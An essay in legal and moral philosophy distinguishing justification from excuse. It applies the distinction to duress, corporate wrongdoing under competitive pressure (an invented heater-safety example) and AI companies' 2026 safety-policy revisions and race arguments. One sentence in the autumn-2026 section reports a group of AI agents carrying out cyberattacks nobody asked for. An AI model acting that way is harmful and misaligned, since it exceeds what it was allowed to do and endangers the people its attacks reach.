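Robinson wants the public to know when a court has excused someone. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) used an idea of Bentham's to develop an argument for keeping this quiet. Conduct rules guide how the public behaves, and decision rules guide how officials deal with people. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and "imprison anyone convicted of stealing" is a decision rule. Fletcher had already assigned justifications to the rules for the public and excuses to the rules for judges. Dan-Cohen asked what would happen if each group could hear only its own rules.

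He imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he called acoustic separation. Lawmakers have long disagreed about duress, because excusing people who commit crimes under threat seems fair but may encourage them to give in. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that the law should be clearest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. With acoustic separation, lawmakers could avoid the choice by telling the public never to commit the crime and telling judges not to punish anyone who committed it under duress. The excuse would not encourage people to give in to threats, because they would not know about it.

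In the real world, people can find out about the excuse, and knowing about it weakens the prohibition. But Dan-Cohen thought real societies have partial acoustic separation, because some legal messages reach officials more reliably than they reach the public. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide for law students, gives an example. A judge can declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse, which is all that most people will hear, and then acquit an ignorant defendant on the technical ground that the offence required knowledge of the law.

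Dan-Cohen offered this as an interpretation of what legal systems already do, not as a recommendation, and he accepted that it raises moral dilemmas. He also saw that people might work out the secret rules from the pattern of verdicts.

Police officers would find that easier than most people, because they have legal training and get advice from unions and lawyers. If German courts had quietly excused every officer who threatened a kidnapper, other officers would soon have found out. A large company with its own legal department would be at least as well informed.

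Israel provides a partial test of what happens when officials learn about a defence in advance. As Ambos recounts, a government commission had recommended "moderate" physical pressure on terrorist suspects. In 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court said that an interrogator who used such methods to save lives could probably plead necessity if prosecuted. Ambos's approach assumes that states will prosecute torture, but he notes that Israel's practice since the ruling has been the opposite. *The Protection of Human Dignity in Interrogations* (2013) observes that the ruling also concerned the fight against terrorism, while Daschner was doing routine police work. Interrogators who regularly question terrorist suspects have more opportunity to plan around a defence than an officer who faces one desperate case in a career.

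This somewhat supports the worry that advertising a defence weakens the prohibition. But the defence was necessity, which Ambos classes as a justification in its usual form, so interrogators could have concluded they would be doing the right thing. And if prosecutors rarely bring charges, courts rarely check whether the conditions of the defence were met. The experience may reflect the lack of prosecutions more than the announcement of an excuse.

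The terms of an excuse also affect how much it weakens a prohibition. Suppose a court announces that it will excuse officers who could not fairly have been expected to resist the pressure they were under. As Fletcher noted, an officer who acts while counting on such an excuse weakens their claim to it. But if officers learn that anyone who threatens a suspect to save a child will receive a suspended fine, they can easily plan on that. So the European court had reason to worry about the Frankfurt sentence, even though the Frankfurt judges had refused to recognise an excuse.

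Secrecy would also be unfair to the people excuses are meant to protect. A woman forced by a gang to carry drugs may be too frightened to go to the police if she thinks no court would excuse her. If judges had to hide the excuse, they could not explain why they acquitted her, and nobody could check whether they treated the next defendant the same way. It is better to publish the excuse and its limits, and to state in each case that the act was wrong.

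## A company that cuts safety because its rivals do: whether a firm can be excused

Daschner gave his order himself, so it was clear whose conduct the Frankfurt court was judging. When a company does harm, several people usually share the decision, and the pressure on them may come from a competitor's prices rather than a danger to life.

Suppose a company sells 500,000 electric heaters a year at $40 each and makes a profit of $3 on each one. Before shipping a heater, its engineers run it at full power for an hour. This costs $4 and catches a wiring fault that would otherwise start a fire in about one heater in 100,000. No law requires the test. The company's rivals stop testing and cut their prices to $36. If the company matches that price and goes on testing, it will lose $1 on every heater, or $500,000 a year. If it keeps its old price, most of its customers will leave. The directors vote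 to drop the test, the engineers dismantle the equipment, and the company's heaters start causing about five more house fires a year. (The figures are invented.)

The directors say they had no choice, and that if the company had closed, its customers would have bought untested heaters from its rivals and the same fires would have happened. This is a plea from competition, a claim that a company may continue a dangerous activity, or is not to blame for it, because its rivals would continue even if it stopped. AI companies have said similar things about their rivals. But as Judge Li objected in Erdemović's case, every member of a firing squad could say this about the others, and so could every maker of heaters. The company needs a further reason, such as a threat to its survival.

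### Whether there is a company to blame

A company needs an excuse only if it can do wrong. Silver and Garofalo describe the main positions in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*. Some scholars think a company is a legal fiction or a web of contracts, so it cannot have obligations. Others think that blaming the company is shorthand for blaming its shareholders or employees. A third group, including the philosophers Peter French, Christian List and Philip Pettit, thinks companies are agents with their own obligations. Rich (2016) explains French's account in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*: when employees follow the company's procedures for making decisions, what they do counts as the company's act. The legal philosopher John Finnis replies that only individual people are rational and that talk of corporate agency is a metaphor.

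List and Pettit support their view with a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Rich (2018), in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?*, adapts it to show how a company could love a film actor whom none of its three members loves. The heater company could face the same puzzle. Suppose its three directors agree to drop the test only if their rivals have abandoned it for good, the company cannot survive if it keeps the test, and the danger to customers is small. They vote on each condition separately.

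| | Rivals have stopped for good | Company cannot survive with the test | Danger is small | Drop the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No director thinks the company should drop the test, yet its procedure leads it to do so. This is a good reason to think a company's decision can differ from what its members believe. But it doesn't make the directors blameless, because they chose the procedure, can see the result and could vote again. The puzzle supports blaming the company as well as its directors.

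### Whether a company can act under duress

Even if companies can do wrong, they may not be able to use the excuses that people use. Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Puzzling About State Excuses as an Instance of Group Excuses*, examines this problem for states, including the objections that a state has no feelings, that its interests may not matter as a person's do, and that it should meet unusually high standards of impartiality. He also discusses gaps in responsibility. One reason to hold groups responsible is that otherwise nobody may answer for some of the harm they do, and excusing the group could reopen that gap. He concludes that states may still have some excuses, though not the same ones as individuals.

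Ignorance is probably the easiest excuse for a group to share. *Group Excuse from Blameless Ignorance* (2021) gives the example of a government that says it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. The heater company can't say something similar, because it knew about the wiring fault, which is why it had a test. It could have done so if nobody had been able to discover the fault.

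Duress is more difficult. Rich thinks it excuses people because they acted from a reasonable fear so great that it overcame their usual moral reasoning. A man who calmly decided that his daughter's life was worth more than the lives of thousands of strangers would not have this excuse. A company can therefore plead duress only if it can be afraid. Rich argues that it can, because its members' fear becomes the company's fear when it drives what the company does.

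Two imaginary cases test how much of a company's decision must come from fear for the company to be excused. In each, the five directors of a gun company must decide whether to sell weapons to a criminal gang. At Guns Ltd., two directors favour the sale and three oppose it, until the gang kidnaps the child of one opponent and he changes his vote. The sale goes through, but two of the three votes for it came from greed, so the company did not act mainly from fear. At The Right Guns, only one director wants to sell, but the gang kidnaps relatives of two others, who then vote for the sale, so most of the votes for it come from fear. Rich would still deny the company an excuse, because the two directors whom nobody had threatened should have done more to stop the sale, if necessary by going outside the voting rules. The two frightened directors might have a personal excuse that the company lacks.

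Rich holds companies to a stricter standard because people choose to create them and the state gives them privileges, such as protecting their investors from their debts. Under this standard, a company has an excuse only when fear is widespread among the people in charge of the decision. The historical example is IG Farben, the German chemical company that supplied the Nazi war effort and used slave labour. After the war, its directors said they had feared for themselves and their families. The court accepted this for most of the charges, but not for the decision to build a factory next to Auschwitz. Rich thinks such widespread fear could excuse the company too, if fear rather than self-interest was the real cause of its crimes.

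The heater company falls well short of this, because its directors fear losing money, and on this account only fear of harm to people excuses. But not everyone bases duress on fear. On Hart's theory, people are excused if they lacked a fair opportunity to obey the law, and a company might lack one even if all its directors were calm.

### Hobbes and the market

Silver and Garofalo look for an excuse that does not depend on fear. Duress and self-defence respond to a particular threat, while a competitive market makes a firm's position constantly insecure. They therefore turn to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which no common authority makes rules, enforces them and keeps people safe from each other. Two people can be in a state of nature with each other but not with everyone, as enemies in a civil war are. Hobbes thought that people in this state should still want to act morally, but need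 not do so when it would make them "prey to others".

Silver and Garofalo derive two conditions from this. The agent must have no assurance that others will obey the norms that protect it, and it must need to break a norm to avoid a serious setback to its vital interests. A person's vital interests include survival and whatever makes life worth living. It would be unfair to blame someone who meets both conditions, since their conduct does not show that they cared too little about the people they harmed.

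The directors and engineers rarely meet these conditions. The law protects their property, and in many countries they can claim unemployment benefits, so they can usually survive their employer's failure. An engineer who is told to dismantle the test equipment or lose her job may be able to plead duress, but her plea would depend on the threat to her, not on competition between firms.

The company is less secure. The state will stop a rival from blowing up the company's factory, but not from taking all its customers, and competition law encourages rivals to try. Silver and Garofalo compare this to a government that makes people fight to the death for public entertainment. A rule against forming alliances would not make the contestants any safer.

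The comparison is exaggerated, because the contestants never agreed to fight, whereas investors choose to start a company and may close it. Also, when a company loses customers to a cheaper product, normally no one has breached a norm that protects the company. The heater market fits the theory better than most markets do, because the norm of testing, which exists to protect customers, also protects each manufacturer from being undercut as long as they all follow it.

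### What the excuse assumes

The argument works only if the company is an agent, has vital interests of its own, such as survival, and matters enough morally for those interests to count. Most philosophers who accept that companies are agents deny that they matter enough morally. List and Pettit, for example, deny that companies have rights like ours, because companies cannot feel anything. Silver and Garofalo argue that anyone who wants to excuse a firm because of competition has to accept all three assumptions, though they do not endorse the assumptions themselves.

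Silver and Garofalo argue that a company cannot claim an excuse on behalf of its employees, because although they would suffer if it failed, their vital interests are usually safe. This is convincing in a rich country with a good welfare system, but less so in a poor town where the company is the only employer.

Even if the company has no excuse, Silver and Garofalo think the public may lack the standing to blame it. Condemning the directors would be hypocritical, because most people would have done the same in their place, and the public set up the competitive market and enjoys its low prices. Silver and Garofalo treat this as equivalent to an excuse, but an excuse holds against everyone, while standing depends on who is complaining. A manufacturer that went bankrupt because it refused to stop testing could blame the heater company without hypocrisy.

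### Where the excuse runs out

Companies are always under some threat, so an excuse based on competition could cover almost anything. Silver and Garofalo limit this excuse using the idea of competitive disadvantage, which they take from the study of business strategy. The heater company would have to show that reasonable managers could expect the test to leave it at a substantial disadvantage overall, and that it had no less unethical way to avoid that disadvantage. It would not be excused if it could have kept its customers at $40 by advertising the test, found a cheaper test, or made up the loss on other products.

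The excuse does not apply to monopolies, firms under government protection, or firms too small to be agents distinct from their owners. It also covers only moral blame, so the company might still face prosecution if it broke the law, and it would still have to compensate the families whose houses burned.

The philosopher Joseph Heath, whom Silver and Garofalo discuss, would excuse only companies that have lobbied for rules to remove the competitive pressure. Silver and Garofalo agree that lobbying usually costs too little for competition to excuse a company that doesn't do it. If the heater company had persuaded the government to make the test compulsory, and the government had enforced the rule, the company could have kept testing without being undercut. If it never lobbied for such a rule, its claim to have had no choice is much weaker.

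These limits still leave the excuse too wide. Silver and Garofalo would sometimes excuse a firm for being the first to adopt an unethical practice, if going first brings an advantage and waiting would leave the firm seriously behind. Several manufacturers could each have good reason to suspect that the others will stop testing, and so stop before anyone else has. Fletcher was right that even an excuse involves some weighing of harms, but neither of the two conditions limits the harm to outsiders, so the company's excuse would seem to be as good if its products caused five thousand fires as if they caused five.

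### Whether rivals can make it permissible

In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, Kavka argues that competitors' misconduct can sometimes justify violating a moral rule. He distinguishes offensive violations, which seek an advantage over people who obey the rule, from defensive ones, which avoid a disadvantage against people who don't. In his main example, a manufacturer pays a bribe to save a contract on which his life's work depends, knowing that foreign competitors will pay if he refuses. Kavka thinks this is permissible, partly because the main losers are other firms that pay bribes.

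Kavka restricts the argument in four ways. The law must be failing to restrain the competitors, and they must be able to destroy the company. The vital interests of its owners or employees must depend on its survival, because he thinks a company has no significant right to survive for its own sake. Finally, those interests must outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and to competitors who still obey the rule. For example, two armed enemies in an elevator may keep their guns pointed at each other, but whether they may do so is highly debatable if the elevator is full of children.

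The people who buy the heaters are in the same position as the children. Kavka concludes that a similar company would probably be wrong to advertise a dangerous product deceptively to keep up with an unscrupulous rival, because it might survive anyway and might have a legal remedy. The heater company could reply that it has no hope of surviving otherwise, that it has no legal remedy, and that its customers would just buy untested heaters elsewhere. But they would do so only after it closed. While it stays in business and keeps testing, it prevents about five fires a year. If the interests on each side were almost equal, Kavka would allow that the company might have an excuse even though it acted impermissibly.

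Heath objects that defensive cuts differ from offensive ones only in the company's state of mind, so every firm will regard its own cuts as defensive. Silver and Garofalo's test of what reasonable managers could foresee is better here because outsiders can check it against the evidence.

In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), Green proposes five conditions under which common practice justifies joining in. One is that refusing would cause unavoidable harm, which can include going out of business. This favours the heater company. But Green also asks whether joining in would encourage others to behave badly, and what would follow if everyone knew that such conduct was acceptable. If manufacturers could always drop a test once a rival had dropped it, the least careful company would set the standard for the industry. That counts against the heater company even if its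 own decision does not change the number of fires.

### If the law requires the test

Now suppose a regulation requires the company to run the test, but inspectors rarely visit and its rivals ignore the rule. Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, argues that the company must obey even if doing so puts it out of business. Every business relies on other people to respect its legal rights to property and money, so it cannot consistently ignore the laws that give other people such rights. A shop that evades tax because its competitors do could not fairly complain about customers who shoplift to even things up. Hughes extends the argument to safety regulations, because everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from other people.

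He allows some exceptions. People need not obey a tax law if it would take away their only means of staying alive, and a custom can replace a law. Hughes and Kavka both accept that companies in Italy in the 1970s could underreport their profits, because the tax authorities expected it and treated each return as an opening bid. Kavka accepts this because an honest company would have paid more than its fair share, and Hughes because custom had replaced the written law. Neither reason helps the heater company much. Its customers get nothing in return for the danger, and a practice among manufacturers is not a custom unless the wider community accepts it.

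Hughes also thinks a removal firm may ignore one-hour parking limits if a competitor does and the firm could not otherwise compete. Removal firms need somewhere to park, but not the fairest and most efficient system of parking. The heater company could similarly argue that everyone needs some safety standards but nobody needs this one. The best reply, adapted from what Hughes says about property, is that reasonable people disagree about how safe a heater should be, so customers cannot know what to expect unless manufacturers defer to a public standard.

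### The firm, its directors and its engineers

| View | The company | The directors | The engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are not agents | Nothing to excuse | To blame | To blame for their own part |
| Rich | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse, unless someone threatened them with harm |
| Silver and Garofalo | Excused, if its survival matters morally and it had no better option | Not excused by competition | Not excused by competition, but possibly by duress |
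| Kavka | Probably not justified | Probably not justified | Probably not justified |
| Green | Probably not justified | Probably not justified | Probably not justified |
| Hughes, if the law requires the test | Must keep testing | Must let the company fail | Must not help to break the law |

Silver and Garofalo's view oddly implies that the company could be excused for a decision while the directors who made it are to blame. They recognise that managers may have conflicting obligations to the firm and to the people it harms, but leave open how to resolve the conflict. The result makes some sense, because the decision saved the company, while the directors' lives were not at risk. But excusing the company then achieves very little, since it must still pay for the fires and the directors still deserve blame. The directors could have left the heater market instead, and they stood to lose mostly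 the shareholders' money.

How much blame the engineers deserve depends on what each of them did. An engineer who warned the directors in writing, lost the argument and then helped to dismantle the equipment is much less to blame than the directors. One who signed certificates for a test that nobody ran has deceived the customers, and the prospect of having to find another job is at most a partial excuse. Gardner's standard of courage would be stricter for her than for a warehouse worker, because customers depend on engineers to object. She would have a much better excuse if losing her job would also have cost her child essential medical treatment, but that excuse would not extend to the company.

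## Anthropic's 2026 change of safety policy: justification or excuse

AI companies have made written pleas similar to those of the imaginary heater company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did so in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy meant to stop it from building models it could not make safe.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was voluntary and relied on conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment in its old form. Anthropic explained that it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier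 AI developers would do the same", and that it would no longer make that promise.

The old promise already had a narrow exception. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had created a serious risk without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to act. Version 3.0 made this exception the basis of the whole policy.

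### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that such a team could not reliably misuse or steal them. Its own, more modest plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

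Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The goals seem to have some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But Anthropic can miss a goal and carry on, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard was a reason to stop.

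Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In some cases, Anthropic may defend going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies already create. If it does so and the risk from the whole industry is high, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must approve the report.

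An appendix on competitors lists the situations in which Anthropic promises to delay. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation that worries it most, a close race against a careless rival.

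In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. That sentence is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, but a company can consider pausing and then decide against it. The July revision also clarified what counts as the dramatic acceleration that makes a model "highly capable", a condition of both promises to delay. If AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down so that overall progress continues at its usual speed, Anthropic says this would not count.

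Other companies have competitor clauses. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let itself relax a safeguard if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says only that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

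| Company | What a rival's conduct can affect | What the company must show about total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether it promises to delay | Why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | How strong its safeguards must be | No meaningful increase |
| Google DeepMind | Whether it follows its protocols | Nothing specified in the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the closest of these to a justification, because it depends on how the change would affect everyone else. But even it does not require the total risk to fall.

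### Sorting the reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic is claiming a justification, because this reasoning implies that continuing would be right. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". So in February the argument could support a change of plan, but it did not yet justify any particular dangerous model.

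In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it neither justifies nor excuses taking the risk. Someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded has a good reason not to fire it. Anthropic seems to agree, since it says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

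The post also blames slow government action and a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety. This matters to a justification because it affects whether a less harmful course was available. A company that has asked for binding rules and failed to get them has a better case than one that never asked.

Anthropic's last reason is that one company may be unable to meet the strictest standards. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Even if nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, as this reason seems to suggest, Anthropic had promised not to build such models without adequate protection, and it could always have kept that promise by not building them. A driver who can't repair his brakes can still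 leave the car at home. So this reason works only if something worse would happen if Anthropic didn't build the models, which is the argument about a less safe world again.

Suppose a company says only that its rivals are moving ahead quickly and that it would lose customers and staff if it stopped. This is at most an excuse, because it does not show that anyone outside the company is better off if it continues, and it is doubtful whether a firm can have such an excuse. The plea is easy to confuse with the justification, which also mentions rivals but depends on what they would do to the world rather than to the company.

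Anthropic also has to answer for withdrawing a promise. Some people may have joined the company, or trusted it, because of the old policy. A promise to be careful whatever rivals do is most valuable when rivals are careless, so their carelessness is a poor reason to withdraw it. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly. It also decided against keeping the old policy in name while defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

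### Why exposing people to a risk can wrong them

AI companies may have something to justify or excuse even though no AI system has yet caused the catastrophe that these policies are about, because imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if no harm results. Suppose a man aims a gun at a sleeping stranger for fun, knowing there is a one-in-a-hundred chance it will fire. It doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Almost everyone would say that he wronged her. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

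Philosophers disagree about why this is wrong. Finkelstein argues in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that a risk is itself a harm to the person exposed to it. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), compares a risk to a trap on a path, which takes away a safe way of walking even if the walker misses it. Sceptics reply that a person who is neither injured nor frightened has lost nothing. On their view, the man with the gun shows a terrible attitude to the sleeping woman but does nothing to her.

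If the sceptical view is right, an AI company that risked killing everyone would never have to answer to anyone for the danger, however great it was. Nobody would be left to complain if the catastrophe happened, and the company would have wronged nobody if it didn't. That is a good reason to hold the company to account when it creates the risk.

Some risks must be permissible, or nobody could drive. Fletcher argued that driving is permissible because drivers impose similar risks on one another. AI companies endanger billions of people who don't build AI and have not agreed to the danger. Many of those people benefit from the products, but a useful product would not normally entitle its maker to take a substantial chance of killing everyone. A company that takes such a chance needs a justification, even if nobody is killed.

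### Nine, ten and eleven per cent

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10% if a careful AI company leaves the field. This and the other percentages in the example are invented, but they are not wildly out of line with expert opinion. More than half of the 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point represents 80 million expected deaths.

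| Chance of catastrophe if the company stays | What the company believes | Its best plea |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | Justification, if it had no better option |
| 11% | 9%, on good evidence | Reasonable mistake |
| 11% | 11% | Pressure |
| 9% | 11% | Justification on Robinson's theory only |

If staying reduces the chance to 9%, it prevents 80 million expected deaths, and the company can begin to argue that it is choosing the lesser evil, but it must also show that no less harmful course was available. If it could stay in business and bring the chance down to 7% by suspending its most dangerous research, then continuing at full speed would not be justified.

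The company's presence lowers everyone's chance of dying from 10% to 9%, so everyone has a reason to accept it, much as Parker would have had a reason to accept a fair lottery. This answers the further objection that part of the remaining 9% comes from the company's own models, and that people may not endanger some to save others. A surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs also reduces the number of deaths, but he makes the visitor much worse off. The company's argument is better than any Dudley could offer, but it would fail if the company made some people safer by putting others in more danger, for instance by protecting its own country from a rival while making a worldwide accident more likely.

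A company might instead raise the danger only slightly, from a 10% chance to 10.2%. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a company's own risks look lower beside those that others "unavoidably" create. An extra 0.2 percentage points means 16 million more expected deaths, even though it looks small next to 10%. The company cannot justify this as a lesser evil unless it also prevents another harm at least as great.

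Curing diseases might be such a benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often defended building AI partly on these grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But if rivals would build equally powerful systems anyway, they would also find most of the cures. A company that assumes its rivals would create the same danger without it cannot also assume that they would produce none of the benefits.

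If the true figure is 11% but good evidence pointed to 9%, the company has made a reasonable mistake. On most theories that would excuse the company without justifying what it did. What counts as good evidence is hard to say, because the company has to predict how careful its rivals will be and how they would react if it left. The company also profits from concluding that it should stay, and in the lifeboat case Lord Coleridge objected to letting the person who stands to gain make such a comparison. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, which should make all five less confident.

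Outside scrutiny would help show that a mistake was reasonable. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and another official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A company that seeks independent criticism when it doesn't have to will have a much better excuse if its assessment proves wrong.

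If the company knew that the figure was 11%, its only possible excuse is pressure. It would have to argue that losing its business was so terrible that nobody could demand that it avoid 80 million expected deaths. Erdemović faced a real risk of being shot, and it was still doubtful whether he had a full excuse for killing about seventy people. Alexander argues that AI executives are sincere about the dangers, since many of them gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. That is a good reply to people who think the warnings are a marketing trick, but an executive who sincerely believes the danger is serious cannot later plead ignorance of it.

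The case in the last row of the table resembles that of the bomb thief. A company that thinks it is making a catastrophe more likely, and continues for the money, may in fact be making one less likely. If so, Robinson would say it acted permissibly, while Fletcher and Gardner would not.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that companies must improve AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he explained that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-level access, whatever other companies did. But his proposals for limiting the speed of progress depended on agreement between companies in democratic countries, and later between governments.

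Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about commercial incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He also doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's lead weakens an excuse based on competitive pressure more than it weakens a justification, because a leading company can slow down with less fear of ruin but may also have more influence over how its rivals behave.

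Alexander then attacked the idea that careful companies should stop by themselves, in a post called "Against SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks one is unlikely. Without a pause, he wants the companies that care most about controlling AI to be ahead, and he thinks persuading them to stop would help the careless ones. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* is partly a reply to a similar worry he had raised earlier, that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies.

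Alexander is claiming a justification, so his argument has to rest on predictions. Mowshowitz accepts that a worldwide pause will probably not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable calls for companies to stop would probably do more good than harm even if the race continued. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), gives evidence for both sides. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs time to make its systems safe. If that is right, racing first and slowing down later would gain very little time.

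Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the form of Alexander's argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he describes Alexander's fallback plan as a race in which the careful companies build a lead, pause just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and release a safe system at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this amounts to the openly nationalist view that one's own side should win because it is good. He reminds Alexander of a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way.

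An argument can be correct even if careless companies can use it too. If one company really does reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, it does so even if four others wrongly believe the same about themselves. But Buterin gives a good reason not to take a company's word for it. If every company were allowed to race whenever it thought itself the safest, most of those that did so would be mistaken.

### Wars, militias and doomsday devices

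*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander used in his reply to Buterin. Alexander would not ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also supports the less bad of two political parties, and he still uses Twitter although he wishes nobody did. He admits that none of these comparisons is perfect.

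Ukraine's soldiers fight invaders who have made themselves liable to defensive force, whereas an AI company endangers billions of people who threaten nobody. Voting for a flawed party or using a bad website hardly endangers anyone. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they would kill innocent people on the other side. But a country can keep them for decades without using them, while an AI company creates the danger through its ordinary work.

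In one of Pace's alternatives, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A second militia is arming to seize power first, and promises that it will then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too. The obvious answer is to arrest both, because the militia's good intentions do not entitle it to take over the country.

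This comparison shows that the militia creates the same kind of danger it says it wants to prevent. But in Pace's story the government has already stopped the cartels, so the militia can no longer claim necessity, whereas Alexander asks what to do when nobody has stopped them. Pace's last analogy is better on this point. A company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". Most people would want to leave such a company, and would probably say that being slightly smarter doesn't reduce the danger enough, or that the company should be trying something else. Both replies could be wrong in a particular case, so the analogy cannot settle whether Anthropic's presence makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

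### A race that each company helps to cause

The comparison between 9% and 10% assumes that rivals would continue at the same speed if the careful company left. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing leads others to race as well. If so, its departure might slow them down, and the chance of catastrophe might be 8% without it instead of 10%. Staying would then raise the chance from 8% to 9%, and each company's participation would be part of the reason the race seemed unavoidable to it.

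Amodei (2026) concedes some of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says that being ahead helps Anthropic to draw other companies towards better safety practices but "also accelerates the field". For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He believes that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. That is the right comparison for judging whether founding the company was a good idea, but not whether it should continue now, because it may have changed its rivals' behaviour in ways that its departure would not reverse.

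An example with two companies makes the problem clearer. The figures are again invented.

| | Second company continues | Second company stops |
|---|---|---|
| First company continues | 9% | 10% |
| First company stops | 10% | 2% |

If both companies continue, the risk is 9%. If only one stopped, it would rise to 10%, but if both stopped, it would fall to 2%. This differs from Judge Li's firing squad, where one more rifle made no difference, because each company lowers the risk by continuing as long as the other does. But neither would have a safety reason to continue if it were confident that the other would stop, and neither has that assurance. A company that wants to plead necessity should therefore have offered to stop if its rival does, on terms that both can check.

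Anthropic has done part of this. Outside evaluators would make it easier to check such an agreement, and Amodei has called for coordinated limits. In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to match careful rivals but does not explicitly offer to stop if they stop.

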